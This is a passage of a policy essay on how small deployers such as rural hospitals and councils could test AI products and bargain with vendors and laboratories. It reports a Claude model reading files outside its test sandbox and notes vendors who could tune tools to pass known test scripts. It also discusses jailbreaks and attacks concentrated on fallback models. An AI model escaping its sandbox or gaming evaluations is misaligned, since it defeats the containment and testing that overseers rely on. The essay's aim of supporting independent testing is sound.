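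A consortium would find it harder to get early access to test the underlying model. Just Security reports that a recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models. Congress could extend early access to a few independent testers, but it would not be sensible to extend it to thousands of deployers.

### How much can testers learn from outside?

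Testers with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category for training data, source code, logs and other background material. It notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, and that developers decide who gets more.

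*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that being able only to query a model and see its outputs isn't enough for serious scrutiny. One reason, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), is that testers can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so their results depend on how they prompt the model.

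Deployers can still answer many of their questions largely through black-box testing. If the note-taking tool drops an allergy from one note in 20,000, testers need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Suppose each run uses 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable model class in cybersecurity and biology. At those prices, each run would cost 8 cents and the whole test $4,800, or $80 per hospital.

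The runs help only if some scripts contain the fault's trigger. If the tool fails when a patient corrects a relative's account of an allergy, testers could run 60,000 consultations in which nobody does this and miss the fault. Someone with access to the model's internals would have other ways to look for the cause.

A contract could allow such access without handing over the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its weights. The consortium would probably need a university group to do the analysis.

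Alternatively, members could choose products built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and study. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Just Security, estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills. A similar lag would hardly matter for summarising a consultation. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, and members would lose the monitoring that the developer of a closed model can provide.

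### What deployers can see that a laboratory can't

A laboratory may know a model thoroughly and still know little about the products built on it. Anthropic's assessment of misbehaviour focuses on the model itself, even for products Anthropic makes, such as the Claude app. A note-taking vendor adds its own instructions, templates and software, any of which could cause the tool to omit an allergy.

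Deployers also see the effects of a system's outputs, including on people who never use it. When a bank's model blocks a rent payment, the developer may have a record of the model's decision but not of the penalty the landlord charged. If a council's chatbot gives the wrong date for a benefits deadline, the council can ask residents who missed the deadline where they got the date, including those who heard it from a neighbour.

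Laboratories also miss failures in their own specialty. An outside partner caught the new Claude model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during a test, and then found that an earlier model had used the same loophole. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed this and other recent incidents that outside evaluators caught. Those evaluators were specialists, so the episode is stronger evidence for independent testing in general than for testing by hospitals.

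### The Frontier Model Forum

Large developers already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, disclose how it manages their risks, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Just Security notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong.

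Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about flaws in frontier models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page). For example, one member might warn the others about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three members also use the Forum to detect distillation of their models by Chinese competitors.

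The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a flaw includes anything that compromises a model's intended functionality. That could be read to include a missed allergy, but the Forum's examples all concern attacks. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. A consortium of deployers would come much later. It could still ask for warnings about jailbreaks that work on products its members use, such as a council's chatbot.

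### Project Glasswing and the argument over early access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

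Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June, including some in health care and water. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on sixty rural hospitals combined would affect.

Anthropic limited access for good reason, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In June it said that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It also expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so it wanted defenders to start fixing important software before then. Small deployers can benefit without using the model themselves. If the company that makes a hospital's records software uses the model to find and fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the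 update is safer.

The arrangement also gave a few large companies an advantage. Madhavi Singh argued in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that members could secure their products while smaller rivals waited, and that the project left out smaller cybersecurity firms. Singh found the criteria for joining unclear and warned that the exclusive group could violate antitrust law. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, but a small hospital has nobody to do that.

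Project Glasswing has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws. It or its contractors had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) describes an analysis of 34 of the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, and were still assessing the other nine. However, curl's lead maintainer credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that the curl project fixed in October.

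In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders would need to judge an earlier set of results. Even by Anthropic's own figures, a powerful model can produce more findings than experienced programmers can handle, so a council with one IT employee would need somebody to sort through them.

Access has since widened, and from October 6 small organisations and individuals could apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. Organisations must meet security conditions that become stricter on December 15, when passwords and codes that a fake website could capture will no longer be enough to log in.

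Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A consortium that wanted to check software for sixty hospitals would need separate approval for a managed service, in which its staff use the model and members receive reports that the staff have reviewed. Small hospitals would probably prefer this arrangement anyway. The wider access answers part of Singh's complaint, but it is for cybersecurity work and doesn't let anyone examine the model's internals.

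### The Center for Internet Security's pilot with OpenAI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) announced a pilot for small public bodies. OpenAI supplies guided training, hands-on help, and access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity models and products. An initial group of governments and water systems will learn to check which reported weaknesses are real, decide which matter most, and coordinate repairs (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

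CIS promises to include organisations of different sizes and levels of experience, and to publish guidance and lessons for others. Its technology chief told Cybersecurity Dive that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country". Neither CIS nor OpenAI appears to have published any results yet.

This is a promising way to distribute a laboratory's tools. OpenAI could not easily train thousands of towns one by one, and few towns could negotiate with OpenAI. The training also addresses the problem Glasswing exposed, which is that a town needs help with the findings as well as a model that produces them.

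The pilot is part of a $1 billion commitment that OpenAI wants recipients to use within six months, and the company has not announced what small public bodies will pay once the subsidy ends. Many towns may then drop out, as most members of CIS's MS-ISAC did when it began to charge. The pilot also covers only cybersecurity, so it won't help a council whose chatbot gives residents the wrong benefits deadline.

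### What a consortium can bargain for

Most small deployers buy from product vendors, which often get their models from a laboratory. If sixty hospitals each pay a note-taking vendor $30,000 a year, the vendor receives $1.8 million from them. A vendor with sales of $50 million would not want to lose that, but the loss would barely affect a large laboratory. The consortium should therefore negotiate with the vendor and ask it to obtain matching promises from the laboratory. It should leave each hospital free to sign different terms to limit the antitrust risk.

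Members need notice before a model changes, and the notice should cover default settings as well as new versions. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well Claude resists hidden instructions, found that it had mislabelled results in earlier system cards. It thought it had tested some models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but the reasoning had stayed on because a default had changed. If specialists working with Anthropic can miss such a change, a hospital probably will too.

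The notice should also explain when a product switches between models. Claude Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models when its safety filters detect a sensitive subject. In one coding test, an older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and every successful attack was on that model. A consortium testing such a product could easily attribute a failure to the wrong model if it didn't know which one had answered. A reasonable clause might require two weeks' notice of planned changes, immediate notice of emergency ones, and a record of which model produced each answer.

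Incident notices would partly make up for the lack of usage logs. The vendor could promise to tell the consortium's desk within three days if any customer reported a failure that might seriously hurt someone, and to send monthly totals for lesser failures. It should also preserve the relevant records on request. Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention by default. If the note-taking vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of a failure in June would be gone by the time a similar report arrived in September.

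The consortium needs a test account with no real patient data but the same settings as the live product. The account's usage limit must allow tens of thousands of runs, and the vendor must not be able to veto publication of the results. The vendor should also let the consortium test each major update before hospitals receive it.

People who find flaws need protection from the vendor too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product* (2025) found that 46 AI vendors proactively clarified their positions on AI vulnerabilities, 115 were silent and 103 were restrictive. In earlier research summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. According to the summary, AI companies often use their terms of service to block safety research, or suspend researchers who report flaws.

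A consortium could start from the safe harbour for AI testing published in January 2026 by HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive reports of security flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if somebody else pursues a claim.

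The promise applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a note-taking vendor adopts it, a tester might still violate the terms of the laboratory that supplies the model, so the vendor should also get the laboratory's permission. A pharmacist who reports a missing allergy isn't doing research, so the contract should separately forbid the vendor from penalising customers who report faults to the consortium.

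Vendors can refuse any of this. A hospital can drop a note-taking tool fairly easily, but replacing its records system may take a year or more, so its threat to leave that system's supplier isn't very credible. A law could give the same rights to every deployer, including those with no bargaining power.

### The risk of depending on the supplier being judged

The more help a consortium gets from a supplier, the more it has to lose by criticising that supplier. If free credits cover most of its testing, publishing a bad result could put the next year's credits at risk. Under the Cyber Verification Program's terms, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The rule is sensible, but a tester trying to make a model misbehave can look much like someone misusing it. The consortium should pay for essential tests from members' dues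 and get written approval for its methods in advance.

Access to a model can also end for reasons unrelated to the consortium, as it did when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A reporting desk that relied on one of them to sort incidents would have needed a replacement immediately, so desks should regularly test their software with a second supplier's model.

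Using a supplier's model to grade that supplier's products is a subtler problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, notes that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were judging. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

Suppose a note-taking tool omits something important from 2% of notes. An AI judge that misses a fifth of these omissions would measure a rate of 1.6%. If another judge tended to overlook the same things as the tool and missed three fifths of them, it would measure 0.8%, and the tool would seem twice as good. Comparing each judge's marks with those of doctors would show that the second judge misses more omissions.

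A vendor may also see the consortium's test scripts, since they run on its software, and could adjust the tool to pass them. Anthropic generally avoids testing its models with prompts it used in training, because that could make the results unreliable. A consortium could similarly hold back half its scripts until after a major update. If the tool handled 98% of the old scripts correctly but only 90% of equally difficult held-back ones, the consortium should trust the lower figure and ask the vendor to explain the difference.
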